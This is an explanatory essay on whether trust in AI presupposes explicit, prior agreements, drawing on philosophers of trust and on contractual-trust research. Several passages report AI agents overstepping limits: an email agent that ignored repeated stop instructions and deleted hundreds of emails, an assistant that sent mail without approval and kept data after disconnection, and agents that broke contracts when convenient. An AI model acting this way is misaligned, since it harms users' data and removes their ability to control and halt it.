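# Whether trust in AI systems presupposes explicit, prior agreements about expected behaviour

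## What the question means: trust, reliance and agreement

Trust in an AI system is a person's willingness to depend on what the system does when it could let them down. Psychologists measure this trust, engineers and regulators try to earn it, and some philosophers doubt that it exists. Some researchers hold that trusting an AI system always means trusting it to keep a contract, and that somebody has to make that contract explicit. This claim borrows from an older philosophical debate about trust between people. It has become a practical matter with the spread of AI agents, which are programs that use a person's accounts to send mail, move files and book flights.

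### An inbox and an instruction

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research for Meta's superintelligence work, gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her email. She had told it to suggest what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which an agent shortens the record of its session to make room for more, and the instruction was lost. According to messages that the programmer Simon Willison describes on his weblog, she asked the agent at 6:00 pm what it was doing, then told it to stop three times over the next three minutes. It carried on, and she had to run to her computer to end it. The agent deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

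Yue had trusted the agent to read her mail and judge which of it was clutter. She had also trusted it to wait for her approval and to stop when she told it to. An agent can be good at some of these tasks and hopeless at others, so its suggestions might have been excellent even if it failed to wait or stop.

It is harder to say who agreed to this. Yue typed an instruction and a program processed it. OpenClaw's developers had never told her the program would wait. The first sentence on their website begins "Clears your inbox", as Ahmed points out in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (2026).

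The AI company Anthropic lets users connect its model Claude to their Gmail accounts, and its *Use Google Workspace connectors* explains what Claude can then do. By default, Claude asks for approval before it sends, answers or forwards an email. In Auto mode, it can do these things without asking, unless an automated check flags the action as risky or the user's organisation requires approval. Anthropic warns that the check "can miss risky actions". These rules are clear and users can read them beforehand, but no user helped write them.

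Users do accept Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), a contract they enter into simply by using the product. Under it, they take responsibility for everything Claude does on their behalf and acknowledge that its actions may not "operate as you intended". Anthropic gives no warranty and caps its liability at the greater of $100 or six months' fees. The Loyal Agents project compared the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found that all four put the risk on the user and none expressly accepted a duty of loyalty.

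The typical user of an email agent has a description of its behaviour that they never negotiated, and a contract that guarantees almost nothing about that behaviour. If trust needs an explicit agreement, it is not obvious that either is enough.

### Reliance and betrayal

To rely on something is to act on the assumption that it will behave in a certain way. Tallant (2017), in *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust*, discusses the philosopher Katherine Hawley's example of someone who relies on a shelf to hold some books. If the shelf comes off the wall, she may be annoyed or wish she had used longer screws, but it would be silly to blame the shelf, because it had no commitment to hold anything up.

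People can also rely on one another without trust. Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock. Annette Baier observed in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that if he had slept in one day, they might have felt disappointed, but he would not have let them down. Reliance can also continue after trust is lost. After someone has poisoned food on the shelves of the local shop, people may have no choice but to keep buying there. They no longer trust, but they can rely on the new security guards to frighten off poisoners.

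Trust leaves a person open to betrayal as well as disappointment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, most philosophers accept that trust is reliance plus some extra factor, but they disagree about what that factor is. Baier thought it was the other person's goodwill, while Hawley thought it was the other person's commitment, which need not have been stated. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* explains a related distinction that Paul Faulkner draws between two kinds of expectation. One is a prediction, like expecting rain. The other is the trusting person's belief that someone ought to come through and will do so for that reason.

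Betrayal is a useful but imprecise test for trust. The philosopher Zac Cogley has complained that theorists use feelings of betrayal to detect trust even though nobody has examined betrayal itself. Some cases also fit the test poorly. Parents sometimes lend a teenager the family car while believing that the teenager may well abuse their trust, hoping this will make the teenager more responsible. If the car comes back dented, they can hardly claim betrayal, yet many philosophers would still say that they trusted the teenager.

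A workable definition of trust is reliance, or readiness to rely, that carries an expectation whose failure can count as betrayal. The definition includes readiness to rely because of a case described by Tallant. Ethel is going on holiday, and two good friends, Alice and Alistair, each offer to water her plants. She picks Alistair because he has had a hard time lately and the job would get him out of the house. Ethel never relies on Alice, but that doesn't mean she doesn't trust her.

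The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that, past a certain point, the more a person monitors and constrains someone, the less they are trusting them. A user who reads and approves every outgoing email hardly needs to trust the agent about sending. She needs to trust it when she switches on Auto mode, or when she gets tired and starts clicking "approve" without reading.

Can software betray a user? Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) report in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* that some philosophers call trust in AI "conceptual nonsense" because an AI system has no motives of the right kind. On this view, people can only rely on AI, as they rely on a chair. People do talk as if they trusted it, though. In one study that the review describes, participants found "I trust the AI" natural and "I trust the moon" unnatural.

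The language of betrayal also appears in real complaints. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674*, Katie Jacobs Stanton, the founder of Moxxie Ventures, had connected an AI assistant called Instinct to her email, and it sent a message without checking with her first. The message was innocuous, but Stanton said that this broke her trust, and she cut off the assistant's access. Since the message did no damage, her complaint was about permission. Such a complaint fits trust much better than reliance on a chair, though it leaves open whether she was betrayed by the software, by the company behind it, or by nobody.

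### Trusting someone to do something

People rarely trust anyone with everything. Someone might trust a neighbour to water the plants but not to look after a daughter. Philosophers write this kind of trust as "A trusts B to do X" and call it three-place trust, because it has three terms (A, B and X). "A trusts B", with no task specified, is called general or two-place trust.

Baier preferred a variant, "A trusts B with valued thing C", because it shows how much discretion people usually hand over when they trust someone, and one way that discretion can be abused. A babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple, and paints it, has acted in an untrustworthy way however kind his intentions, because he has taken on more than the parents gave him. Most people pick up the limits of such a job from cues, without needing a list. An email agent that empties an inbox when its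 user wanted suggestions has overstepped in the same way.

The term "contractual trust" can mislead because it has two senses. Tallant uses it for three-place trust, such as "Tasha trusts Marvin to lock the door", which need not involve a contract. The computer scientist Alon Jacovi and colleagues use it more narrowly, for the belief that an AI model will keep to a contract.

Most philosophers treat the three-place form, in which A trusts B to do X, as basic. Hawley defines general trust in terms of it, as reliance on a person to meet whatever commitments they may have. Domenicucci and Holton disagree. They point out that hardly anyone would analyse Antony's love for Cleopatra as a three-place relation, and trust may be like love in this respect. The disagreement bears on the claim about contracts because a contract has to specify X. If people can trust with no particular task in mind, it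 is unclear what the parties would write down.

Trust is an attitude of the person trusting, while trustworthiness is a property of whoever or whatever they trust, and either can exist without the other. Everett and colleagues separate four things: whether a system merits trust, whether people perceive that it does, whether they have the attitude of trust, and whether they act on it. These often don't match. In one cross-cultural study that they cite, people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but shifted their judgements about as much on the advice of either. Heavy use of an AI system is therefore rather weak evidence that its users trust it. Trust can also grow without any change in the system, as when a run of good results on a test inbox gave Yue a reason to go further with the same agent.

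### Expectations, promises and contracts

Most of the words for what one party may count on from another differ in whether anyone has stated the behaviour and whether the other side has accepted it.

| Term | Stated? | Accepted by the other side? | Example with an email agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | Perhaps | Perhaps | A user assumes that the agent will not write to her ex-husband |
| Specification | Yes, in writing | Not necessarily | A help page lists the actions that need approval |
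| Promise | Yes, by the side that has to perform | Not necessarily | A developer announces that it will never sell users' mail |
| Explicit agreement | Yes | Yes | A user and a developer settle together what the agent may delete |
| Contract | Usually | Yes | A user takes up a service on the developer's terms |

A specification describes how a system should behave, but may not bind anyone. A promise binds the person who makes it, even if the other person hasn't accepted it. For example, Alice can promise to water Ethel's plants before Ethel has said yes. An agreement needs both sides to accept it. It can be tacit, when people settle into an arrangement without putting it into words, or explicit, when they state it. A contract, in the ordinary legal sense, is an agreement that a court may enforce. Writers on AI often use "contract" more loosely, for any behaviour that a user may count on from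 a system.

The second test is hard to apply. A user accepts Anthropic's terms by opening the product, and accepts a revised version by continuing to use it. That may be enough in law, but it is much less clear whether this kind of acceptance could support trust, since a user can accept the terms without reading them. Yue's instruction raises the opposite problem. She stated her terms clearly, but it is hard to identify anyone who accepted them.

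### Stated, and stated in time

"Explicit" and "prior" are separate conditions, though they often appear together and people easily mistake them for one. An expectation is explicit if someone has put it into words, and prior if it was in place before the act that meets or breaks it.

People hold many expectations in advance without stating them. Someone who walks into isolated library stacks trusts the other readers to be looking for books and not to attack anyone, without saying so. Baier compares trust to air, which people notice "only when it becomes scarce or polluted". On her view, people normally trust first and become aware of what that trust involved only later, often when they are harmed.

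People put other expectations into words only after a failure. Claire Vo, a founder of AI products, disconnected the Instinct assistant from her Google account, and three hours later it summarised some of her emails. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1675*, the connection was off, but the assistant had kept copies. Few people who disconnect a service would think to tell it to forget what it has already read, though that instruction is easy to write after such a failure. Instinct's operator likewise made changes to prevent some actions after early users such as Stanton had raised security concerns.

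Whether an instruction is prior also depends on the act in question. Yue's first instruction was explicit and came before everything the agent did. Her "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 was just as explicit, but it came before only some of the agent's commands, because others had already run.

### Three readings of the claim

The claim that trust in AI presupposes an explicit, prior agreement can mean at least three things, and each depends on different evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry helps to distinguish them because it separates several ways in which trust can go wrong. The conditions for trust may not exist, a person may trust on poor evidence, or they may trust someone who turns out not to deserve it.

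The constitutive reading holds that without an explicit agreement there is only reliance, not trust, whatever people call their attitude. A single counterexample would refute this claim. It would have to be a real case of trust, open to betrayal, in which nobody had stated and accepted any terms beforehand. A defender could reply that the example is mere reliance, but would need an argument for this that does not assume the constitutive reading. The defender could instead say that the parties had a tacit agreement, but that gives up the claim that the agreement must be explicit.

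On the evidential reading, people can trust without an agreement, but not on good grounds. The argument is that users need an agreement to know what to check the system against, and without one they can only hope. Refuting this reading requires a case in which a person had no agreement but had good reason to trust, for example from a long record of relevant experience. Any such case would also refute the constitutive reading, because well-founded trust is still trust. Showing only that people trust without agreements would not refute the evidential reading, because their trust might be unwise.

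On both readings, an agreement is necessary for trust, or for good trust, but not sufficient. Yue's inbox therefore refutes neither. If her instruction counts as half of an agreement, her story shows that explicit instructions can fail to control a system, which a defender of either reading could accept.

On the practical reading, developers ought to provide explicit agreements whether or not trust depends on them. This reading could be true even if the other two are false, because developers might have good reason to write terms down even if people can trust AI systems, and on good grounds, without them. The examples of babysitters and library stacks therefore don't count against it. Evidence that such agreements do users no good, because people don't read them or read too much into them, would count against it. So would evidence that developers would protect users better by putting the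 same effort into testing, safer defaults or compensation.

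## The claim that all trust in AI is trust in a contract

The claim comes from research on explainable AI, which tries to show people why a model gave the answer it did. Researchers often justify this work by saying that explanations build trust. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) criticized the field for seldom explaining what trust in AI was, and tried to define it.

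Jacovi and colleagues' account covers only systems that users credit with intentions. If a person sees no intention behind an automated system, they call her attitude reliance. They accept that AI systems have no real intentions, but they think "trust" is the right word because people treat these systems as if they did. This is a quick answer to the philosophers who call trust in AI conceptual nonsense. It makes the distinction between trust and reliance depend on how the user sees the system.

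### Risk and anticipation

Jacovi and colleagues start from a common definition of trust between people, in which A trusts B if A believes that B will act in A's best interest and A accepts being vulnerable to B's actions. They take two ideas from this definition, vulnerability and anticipation.

A user is vulnerable when she knows the system could do something that harms her. If a loan officer uses a credit-scoring model and the score is wrong, the applicant may default. The question of whether the officer trusts the model arises only if he thinks a default is possible and would be bad. The applicant is exposed too, because the model could deny her a loan she deserves. But someone who asks a model a question she can already answer risks nothing, so we can learn little about trust from her opinion of the model. This rules out a surprising amount of research as evidence about trust. Jacovi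 and colleagues judged that only two or three of the seven datasets in ERASER, a benchmark for explanations of language models, involved tasks laborious enough for people to depend on a model and serious enough for its mistakes to matter.

People trust because they want to anticipate what others will do before they commit themselves. Their expectations may still be wrong, so a user can trust a model without being able to predict its behaviour.

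Distrust is also a belief. A person who distrusts a system refuses to be vulnerable to it because she thinks it will let her down. Someone who has never heard of the system neither trusts nor distrusts it.

### A credit model that is right half the time

Jacovi and colleagues use an example to show that, if trust is for anticipating something, it is too crude to say that the user anticipates the model being correct. In their example, a model makes yes-or-no decisions and is right 50% of the time, no better than a coin. It seems that nobody could trust it to be correct. But its mistakes follow a pattern, and an explanation reveals that pattern to the user. A credit model, for instance, might be more accurate for some groups of applicants than for others.

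Some invented numbers show how this works. The model judges 1,000 applicants, half of them salaried and half self-employed.

| Who decides (invented figures) | Right about salaried applicants | Right about self-employed applicants | Right in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coin | 250 of 500 | 250 of 500 | 500 |
| The model | 400 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 500 |
| An officer who knows the model's pattern | 400 of 500 | 400 of 500 | 800 |

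An officer who knows only the model's overall accuracy has no reason to prefer it to the coin. Once she knows the pattern, she can follow the same model on salaried applicants and do the opposite of what it recommends on self-employed ones. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trust in a model's correctness is really trust that the user can tell its good cases from its bad ones.

But nobody promised the officer anything. She learned the pattern from an explanation, and she could have learned it by keeping a tally. People do seem to learn this way. In the experiments in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), some systems were confidently wrong about one type of input, and users came to trust them less on that type. As few as five such mistakes could lower trust for many later interactions.

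The example also shows that prediction is not enough for trust. The officer can predict the model's failures on self-employed applicants as well as its successes on salaried ones, but it would be odd to say that she trusts it to fail. Jacovi and colleagues therefore define anticipation as the belief that the AI will work "as intended", and they use the contract to explain what is intended.

### The definitions

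For Jacovi and colleagues, a contract specifies the behaviour that the user anticipates. It can concern any useful function, including accuracy, privacy and fairness. A model that classifies medical samples poorly might still be useful for revealing correlations that researchers could follow up, and a contract could cover that use instead. The contract also includes the context, since a model may do well on samples like those in its training data and badly on unusual ones.

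They then define their main terms, using H for a human, M for an AI model and C for a contract:

- M is trustworthy to C if it is capable of maintaining C.
- H trusts M to C if H perceives M as trustworthy to C and accepts vulnerability to M's actions. If H sees no risk, there is no trust.
- H distrusts M to C if H perceives M as not trustworthy to C and for that reason does not accept vulnerability.
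- H's trust in M is warranted if M's trustworthiness causes it. This holds if someone could, in theory, change M's ability to maintain C and thereby change H's trust. Otherwise the trust is unwarranted.

Distrust is likewise warranted when it results from the model's inability to keep the contract. Jacovi and colleagues think developers should want this kind of distrust, because it lets people use a flawed system for what it can do.

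These definitions don't require anyone to state C or agree to it, because C is whatever H thinks M can do. On their own, they give no reason to think that trust needs an agreement.

Defining trustworthiness as capability is also riskier now than it was in 2021. Capability is clearly not enough to make a person trustworthy, because a capable person may decide not to bother. Jacovi and colleagues thought they could ignore this problem for AI, on the grounds that it has no intent of its own and its capabilities are well defined. But *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) tested language-model agents that negotiated contracts with one another and then had to perform them, and the agents chose to violate their contracts when it was convenient. If "capable" meant only "able", an agent that could keep a contract but broke it whenever that was convenient would still count as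 trustworthy. The definition works better if it requires a system to keep the contract reliably in the circumstances where the user depends on it.

### Two sources of warranted trust

Jacovi and colleagues describe two ways in which a trustworthy model can earn trust. One of these, intrinsic trust, comes from seeing how the model reasons and finding that it matches one's own idea of good reasoning. They compare this to trusting a doctor who cites studies. The patient doesn't have to understand the studies, as long as they are respectable and support what the doctor says. Being able to follow the reasoning is not enough. A layperson can read a small decision tree, but can't tell whether it is any good without some idea of how an expert would approach the task.

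Extrinsic trust comes from how the model behaves, as when patients trust a doctor who has a long record of correct diagnoses. The evidence may be an expert's opinion, the model's performance in real use, or its results on a set of test cases. In each case the user is trusting the evaluation. The evaluation has to resemble the cases in which she will depend on the model, and it has to measure the behaviour she cares about. This can be hard. Fairness, for instance, has several rival measures, and no system can satisfy them all. Summer Yue's test inbox did not resemble her real one closely enough, because it was much smaller.

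Neither source of trust depends on an agreement. A patient can trust a doctor's track record without discussing terms, and a user can trust a model's in the same way.

Trust can also have causes unrelated to trustworthiness. Suppose a company with a large budget builds an accurate model and gives it a beautiful interface. A user who trusts the model because of its interface is right about its accuracy only by luck. Jacovi and colleagues call her trust unwarranted, even though the model will perform as she expects. If the company later puts a worse model behind the same interface, she will still trust it.

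Some later work does not make this distinction. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) describes warranted trust as trust that matches the system's trustworthiness, which would make the lucky user's trust warranted. Jacovi and colleagues are partly responsible for the confusion, because they mention that people sometimes call warranted trust "calibrated". *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) keeps the distinction by calling trust "appropriate" when it matches trustworthiness and "warranted" only when trustworthiness causes it.

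### Testing whether trust is warranted

The causal definition suggests a test in which researchers measure how much people trust a model, make the model better or worse, and then measure trust again. The more trust changes as a result, the more of it was warranted.

In an invented example, two groups of loan officers use the same model, which is right about 90% of applicants. The first group has seen the model's record, and the second has seen only an attractive display. For each of 20 applicants, an officer either accepts the model's decision unseen or makes her own. At first, officers in both groups accept 16 decisions on average. The researchers then secretly cut the model's accuracy to 60% and have everyone work through another batch of applicants, showing them the correct answers afterwards. In a final round of 20 applicants, officers in the first group accept 7 decisions and officers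 in the second accept 15. Trust has fallen by 9 decisions in the first group and by 1 in the second, so the first group had far more warranted trust.

The officers in this example choose whether to depend on the model, and do not just rate it. Miller, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, argues in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) for measuring such choices because people's reported trust often doesn't match what they do. He also thinks an experiment can't show whether an explanation works unless it varies how trustworthy the model is, since an explanation that makes people trust a bad model more does harm.

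Some researchers have run parts of this test. Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed 65 studies, which most often measured appropriate trust by varying how trustworthy a system was and asking people how much they trusted it. One experiment gave participants systems that were 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. Another had each participant use a system whose reliability fell from 100% to 67%, then 50%, then zero. Only about 26% of the studies measured behaviour.

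The test depends heavily on feedback. Loans can take years to go bad, and an officer with an excellent reason to trust a model would go on trusting it until she saw some sign that it had changed. The formal definition has the opposite weakness, because it requires only that some change to the model could, in theory, affect the user's trust. Almost anyone would notice if a credit model started to approve every applicant, so the definition, read literally, makes nearly all trust warranted, even trust based on an attractive display. It is more useful to measure how much trust changes when the model changes.

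The researchers also have to specify which contract they are testing before they interfere with the model. Suppose the officers trust the model to treat men and women equally, and the researchers make it less accurate for both by the same amount. The officers' trust may not change, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that it was unwarranted. This is a good reason for researchers to make the contract explicit, but the officers could take part without ever having put their expectations into words.

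### From anticipation to an explicit contract

Jacovi and colleagues don't set their argument out in numbered steps, but it goes roughly like this:

1. The goal of trust is to anticipate how a system will behave when something is at stake.
2. To anticipate, a person must anticipate something in particular, so trust has a content.
3. That content is a contract.
4. The contract must be explicit.

The statement about the goal of trust is plausible for most uses of AI, but it fits less well with the parents who lend a teenager the car while half expecting him to abuse their trust. In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, Ferrario and Loi (2022) instead build on an account they call "trust as anti-monitoring", which ties trust to the need to watch a system while using it. A user could decide to stop watching without thinking about contracts.

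The step from anticipation to a content looks secure for three-place trust, which names a task, but weaker for general trust, which doesn't. Jacovi and colleagues reply that general trust is made up of many contracts. They quote the psychologist Robert Hoffman, who is as sure that his word processor will cope with simple documents as he is that it will crash when a document gets long. In their view, he trusts it under one contract and distrusts it under another. This account fits the word processor, but it less clearly fits someone who trusts an assistant with her whole inbox and could never list everything she is counting on it not to do.

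If "contract" means only "whatever the user is counting on", the content of trust is a contract by definition, and nothing follows about agreements. But Jacovi and colleagues chose the word partly because it implies that the developer has an obligation to carry out a "prior or expected agreement". An obligation doesn't follow from an expectation. The officer who has worked out her model's pattern expects it to be right about four in five salaried applicants, but her expectation doesn't oblige anyone to keep it that accurate. To conclude that there is an obligation, the argument would need the further premise that someone has undertaken to meet the expectation, or ought to meet it for some other reason.

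The largest gap is in the last step, because what someone trusts an AI to do can be definite without being explicit. The officer's expectation is precise enough to put a number on, and she can check it against every new batch of applicants. Yet she may never have mentioned it to anyone, and the developer may not know about it. By the definitions of Jacovi and colleagues, her trust can be warranted even though nobody has stated a contract, let alone accepted one.

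A defender could reply that most people are not this careful, and that unstated expectations tend to be vague. That is often true, and it is a reason to write expectations down, but people can judge a system before making their standards precise. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, describes someone who examines how a model works, concludes that it is unfair, and only later identifies the definition of fairness it violates. Shen would prefer people to define their contracts first, but this person's distrust was well founded before she could say exactly what was wrong.

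### What the 2021 paper actually supports

Jacovi and colleagues don't always make the same claim about explicitness. In their abstract, they describe trust in AI as trust that some "implicit or explicit" contract will hold. If the contract can be implicit, people can trust an AI without a stated agreement, which contradicts the constitutive reading. The abstract doesn't address whether such trust is well founded or whether developers should write contracts.

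In the body of the paper they contend that all trust in AI is contractual, an idea they trace to Hawley and Tallant. They add that "to discuss Human-AI trust, the contract must be explicit". The opening phrase makes this a rule for researchers, who can't usefully argue about whether people trust a model until they have said what the people trust it to do. This is good advice, and the three-step test shows why. It lends some support to the evidential reading, on which trust without an agreement is not well founded, because anyone who wants to check another person's trust has to specify a contract first. But trust may be well founded before anyone checks it, as when a doctor's patients have excellent reasons to trust her long before a researcher measures their trust.

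At the end of the paper, Jacovi and colleagues advise developers to be explicit about the contracts their models maintain, because a user may otherwise assume a contract that the developer never meant the model to keep. This supports the practical reading, since the warning makes sense only if people can trust on the basis of unstated contracts. Jacovi and colleagues call such trust unwarranted, but this doesn't follow from their own definition, under which the developer's intentions are irrelevant. If the model does keep the contract, and the user trusts it because she has seen it do so, her trust is warranted.

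They also recommend something less than an agreement. As ways of stating a contract, they list documents such as model cards, in which a developer reports what a model is for and how well it performs. A model card is a specification that nobody has to accept. When they matched such documents to the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI, they listed none for several items, including human oversight and fallback plans, both of which Yue could have used.

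Later readers have interpreted the claim in different ways. Mehrotra and colleagues define contractual trust as the belief that an AI agent will uphold an "explicit contract", which excludes implicit contracts. Miller allows a contract to be either legal or social. An air traffic system may have a legal contract to calculate collisions correctly within a time limit, while shoppers may have only a social expectation that a website will recommend suitable products fairly. He says that both kinds "document" the expected behaviour, but nobody has written down the shoppers' expectation, so the example is hard to reconcile with a strict requirement that contracts be explicit.

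### Who sets the contract?

Several writers have since turned the idea into something that people can calculate or audit. They disagree about who decides what the contract contains.

Shen leaves it to the user. He treats an AI system as a tool, a function f that turns inputs into outputs, and objects to treating it like a person. A contract specifies the kind of data on which the user will run the system, the tasks it has to perform, and a rule S that counts its performance as a success (1) or a failure (0). The contractual trustworthiness score is then

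P(S = 1 | B),

the probability, in the user's judgement, that the system will succeed given the evidence B. Shen calls the pieces of evidence "behaviour certificates". Each consists of an observation and a conclusion about how the system will behave. For example, if a model relies on spoons to recognise pictures of chocolate sauce, it will probably fail on pictures of sauce without spoons.

Suppose an officer wants a model to be right about at least 80 of her next 100 applicants, and it was right about 170 of the last 200 (invented figures again). If the new applicants resemble the old ones, and she had no strong opinion beforehand, her score should be close to 0.9. If she raises her requirement to 90, the score drops below 0.2, even though the model is the same and its developer has neither heard of her requirement nor agreed to it.

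A score of this kind is a useful way to decide whether to depend on a system. It makes the contract explicit, but it also shows that explicitness has little to do with agreement. An engineer could score a shelf just as well by estimating the probability that it will hold 40 kilograms of books for ten years. If all trust in AI were contractual only in Shen's sense, it would be hard to distinguish from calculated reliance.

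In *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), Ferrario reads the contracts of Jacovi and colleagues as explicit commitments fixed in advance. A system's designers typically specify these contracts and then enforce them when they retrain the system. Ferrario calls the set of contracts the system's "trustworthiness profile". A profile might require a system to maintain accuracy above 90%, or to keep the false positive rate at or below 7.5% in every demographic group. A separate function measures how well the system meets its contracts over time. In a toy example based only on accuracy, the function's value is 1 when accuracy is at least 90%, 0.5 when it is between 70% and 90%, and 0 below that.

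Ferrario holds that two AI systems must perform the same technical function, have the same profile and fulfil it equally well to count as the same system. If two hospitals buy copies of a tool for finding small fractures but only one retrains its copy carefully, the other copy becomes less reliable. According to Ferrario, the copies are then no longer the same system, even if they have the same name. He also suggests that a developer produces a different system when it adapts a chatbot for a country with stricter rules by adding a new contract on user safety.

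Ferrario doesn't discuss the difficulty this creates for prior agreements. If a user accepts terms for a system and the developer then retrains it under a new profile, she may now be using a system that her agreement doesn't cover. A designer can also write such a profile, test a system against it and file it away without anyone who depends on the system ever reading it. The profile can then help to show whether the system is trustworthy, even though it hasn't caused anyone to trust it.

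*Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care* (Kelly, 2026) comes much closer to an actual agreement. It proposes that a clinical AI system should come with three testable promises. The system's probabilities should match what happens to patients. Its developer should state which patients it is for and show that it works consistently across groups of them. When the system is given unfamiliar data, it should signal uncertainty and, where appropriate, leave the decision to a person.

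For each promise, Kelly specifies the evidence, who must produce it and who must check it. Developers or vendors supply the figures, and the health system's governance staff and clinical safety officer verify them every year and whenever the model or the patients change. If the figures get materially worse than they were at deployment, the health system investigates, has the model retrained or, in serious cases, suspends it. Many of the measures have no accepted threshold, so each health system has to decide what counts as a breach.

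He illustrates the scheme with PrISM, a prototype that helps screen patients for a Danish online mental health service, using data from 1,068 patients. Its average calibration error, the gap between its predicted confidence and its actual accuracy, was 4.1%. A clinic might send a case to a clinician whenever the model was more uncertain than it had been on 95% of its validation cases. The example shows that a hospital could collect the evidence. Kelly did not test whether clinicians with these promises trust the right systems more than clinicians without them.

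Kelly says that users can rely on an AI system when its promises are explicit and kept, and that they must know what they are trusting it with and be able to check. This is close to the evidential reading, but his proposal supports the practical reading more strongly, because it lets a hospital notice that a system is getting worse and obliges someone to act. *Trust Explanations to Do What They Say* similarly recommends that developers provide contracts stating where an algorithm can and cannot be trusted. It adds that automated explanations also come from algorithms, so people need good reason to trust them too.

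Kelly uses "contractual" to mean a professional arrangement for governance that does not define liability. The developer makes the promises, the health system checks them, and clinicians rely on the results. Patients, who have the most to lose if the model is wrong, are not a party to the arrangement.

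## Commitments that nobody has stated

Jacovi and colleagues traced the idea that trust is contractual to two philosophers, Katherine Hawley and Jonathan Tallant. Both wrote about trust between people, and neither required anyone to state what the trust was for. Hawley tied trust to commitments, but many of the commitments she had in mind are never put into words.

### The argument from distrust

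Suppose a man always brings too much lunch to work because he misjudges quantities, and a colleague gets into the habit of eating his leftovers. If he brings a single portion one day, she will go hungry, but she has no grounds for resenting him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes another version from Hawley, in which they enjoy eating together, he describes his plans for the next day's lunch, and she says she is looking forward to it. If he then brings nothing, it seems reasonable for her to feel betrayed. He never promised her lunch, but their conversations seem to have committed him to something.

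Hawley built her account on this difference, first in a 2014 article and then in her book *How To Be Trustworthy* (2019). She held that trusting someone to do something means believing they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. Distrusting them, in her view, means believing they have the commitment but not relying on them to meet it.

Hawley's main argument comes from distrust, which she thought philosophers had neglected. People don't rely on their colleagues to buy them champagne, but they don't distrust them over it either, so distrust must be more than an absence of reliance. Theories that explain trust by people's motives don't easily explain what else distrust involves. Tallant (2022), in *Trusting What Ought to Happen*, describes how Hawley used this point against Russell Hardin, who held that we trust people when we expect them to treat our interests as part of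 their own. The obvious way to extend Hardin's theory to distrust is to say that we distrust people when we don't rely on them and think their motives are bad for us. But Hawley imagines a deeply honourable person who campaigns to have her imprisoned. She can't rely on him for help and knows that he bears her ill will, yet she needn't distrust him, because he is open about what he is doing.

The opposite case is just as much a problem for Hardin. As Lewendon-Evans notes in a review of *How To Be Trustworthy*, Hawley thought that someone who lies and cheats to achieve her goals deserves distrust even if she has no ill will toward anyone. Commitment explains both cases. The campaigner never undertook to help Hawley, whereas anyone who tells people something is committed to telling them the truth.

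Commitment also explains why trust is sometimes out of place. Hawley (2015), in *Featured Philosop-her*, describes trusting a colleague to remind her about a meeting and then feeling cross when no reminder comes. The colleague hasn't shown herself untrustworthy, because she never owed anyone a reminder and sending one would have been a kindness.

A commitment in this sense is not a state of mind. Someone who accepts a party invitation and then can't be bothered to go still has a commitment to go. McGlynn (2023), in *Making life more interesting*, adds that a person who makes an insincere promise also takes on a commitment. Good intentions are not enough for trustworthiness, either. One of Hawley's examples of an untrustworthy person is someone very nice who can't say no, takes on too much and misses her deadlines. Being trustworthy just means avoiding unfulfilled commitments, which people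 can do by keeping their commitments or by making fewer of them. Hawley thought that a person who never commits to anything has a different vice from untrustworthiness, the "clean-hands" vice of over-caution.

### How little a commitment needs

Hawley used a very broad notion of commitment, because her account would fail if only promises counted. People trust one another to do countless things that nobody has promised. Hawley trusted her friends, for example, not to steal the cutlery when they came to dinner. As McGlynn quotes her, commitments can be "implicit or explicit, weighty or trivial", and they can be unwelcome. A role can confer them on someone, and so can customs and shared expectations, unless the person takes steps to disown them. The University of St Andrews' *Prof. Katherine Hawley on Trust, Distrust, and Commitment* gives the example of a best friend who has never said that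 she would help in a crisis, but who has come to play such a part in the other person's life that it would be right to feel betrayed if she stayed away.

In another of Hawley's cases, a girl's friend promises her that she will stay to the end of a party and drive her home. The girl's parent relies on this promise and drinks several glasses of wine, so can't drive to fetch her. Hawley took it that the parent trusts the friend to keep her promise, although she made it to the girl. The promise is explicit, but the parent has no agreement with the friend, who may not know about the wine. Similarly, the people who depend on an AI system have often had no dealings with its developer. If Hawley is right, a patient could trust a developer to keep a promise that it made only to the hospital.

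Hawley also described a case without commitments, in which two armed strangers meet in the desert outside a Wild West town. The town has an uneasy truce, but everyone knows that anything goes in the desert. One stranger may be able to predict whether the other will shoot, but Hawley held that it would be inappropriate either to trust or to distrust him, since nobody has promised, even implicitly, to respect life. If he shoots, he shows many vices, but not untrustworthiness. He still has a moral obligation not to shoot, so a person can have an obligation without having made a commitment. Presumably the same strangers could trust each other in town without speaking, because of the truce.

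The account's breadth is also a weakness, because if any role or custom can create a commitment, a defender can claim to find one wherever people trust. Kirton, in *Matters of Trust as Matters of Attachment Security*, tests this with people who trusted in spite of explicit terms. One was a navy veteran whose ship had sunk. After about twelve hours, a destroyer arrived and rescued the officers first, though they were fairly safe in lifeboats. The enlisted men clinging to a raft waited another six or seven hours, and some drowned. The veteran knew that the procedure put officers first, but his own side's disregard for his life still hurt him more than the enemy attack had. Kirton also describes a couple who agree that neither has to be faithful, and then feel betrayed when one of them sees someone else.

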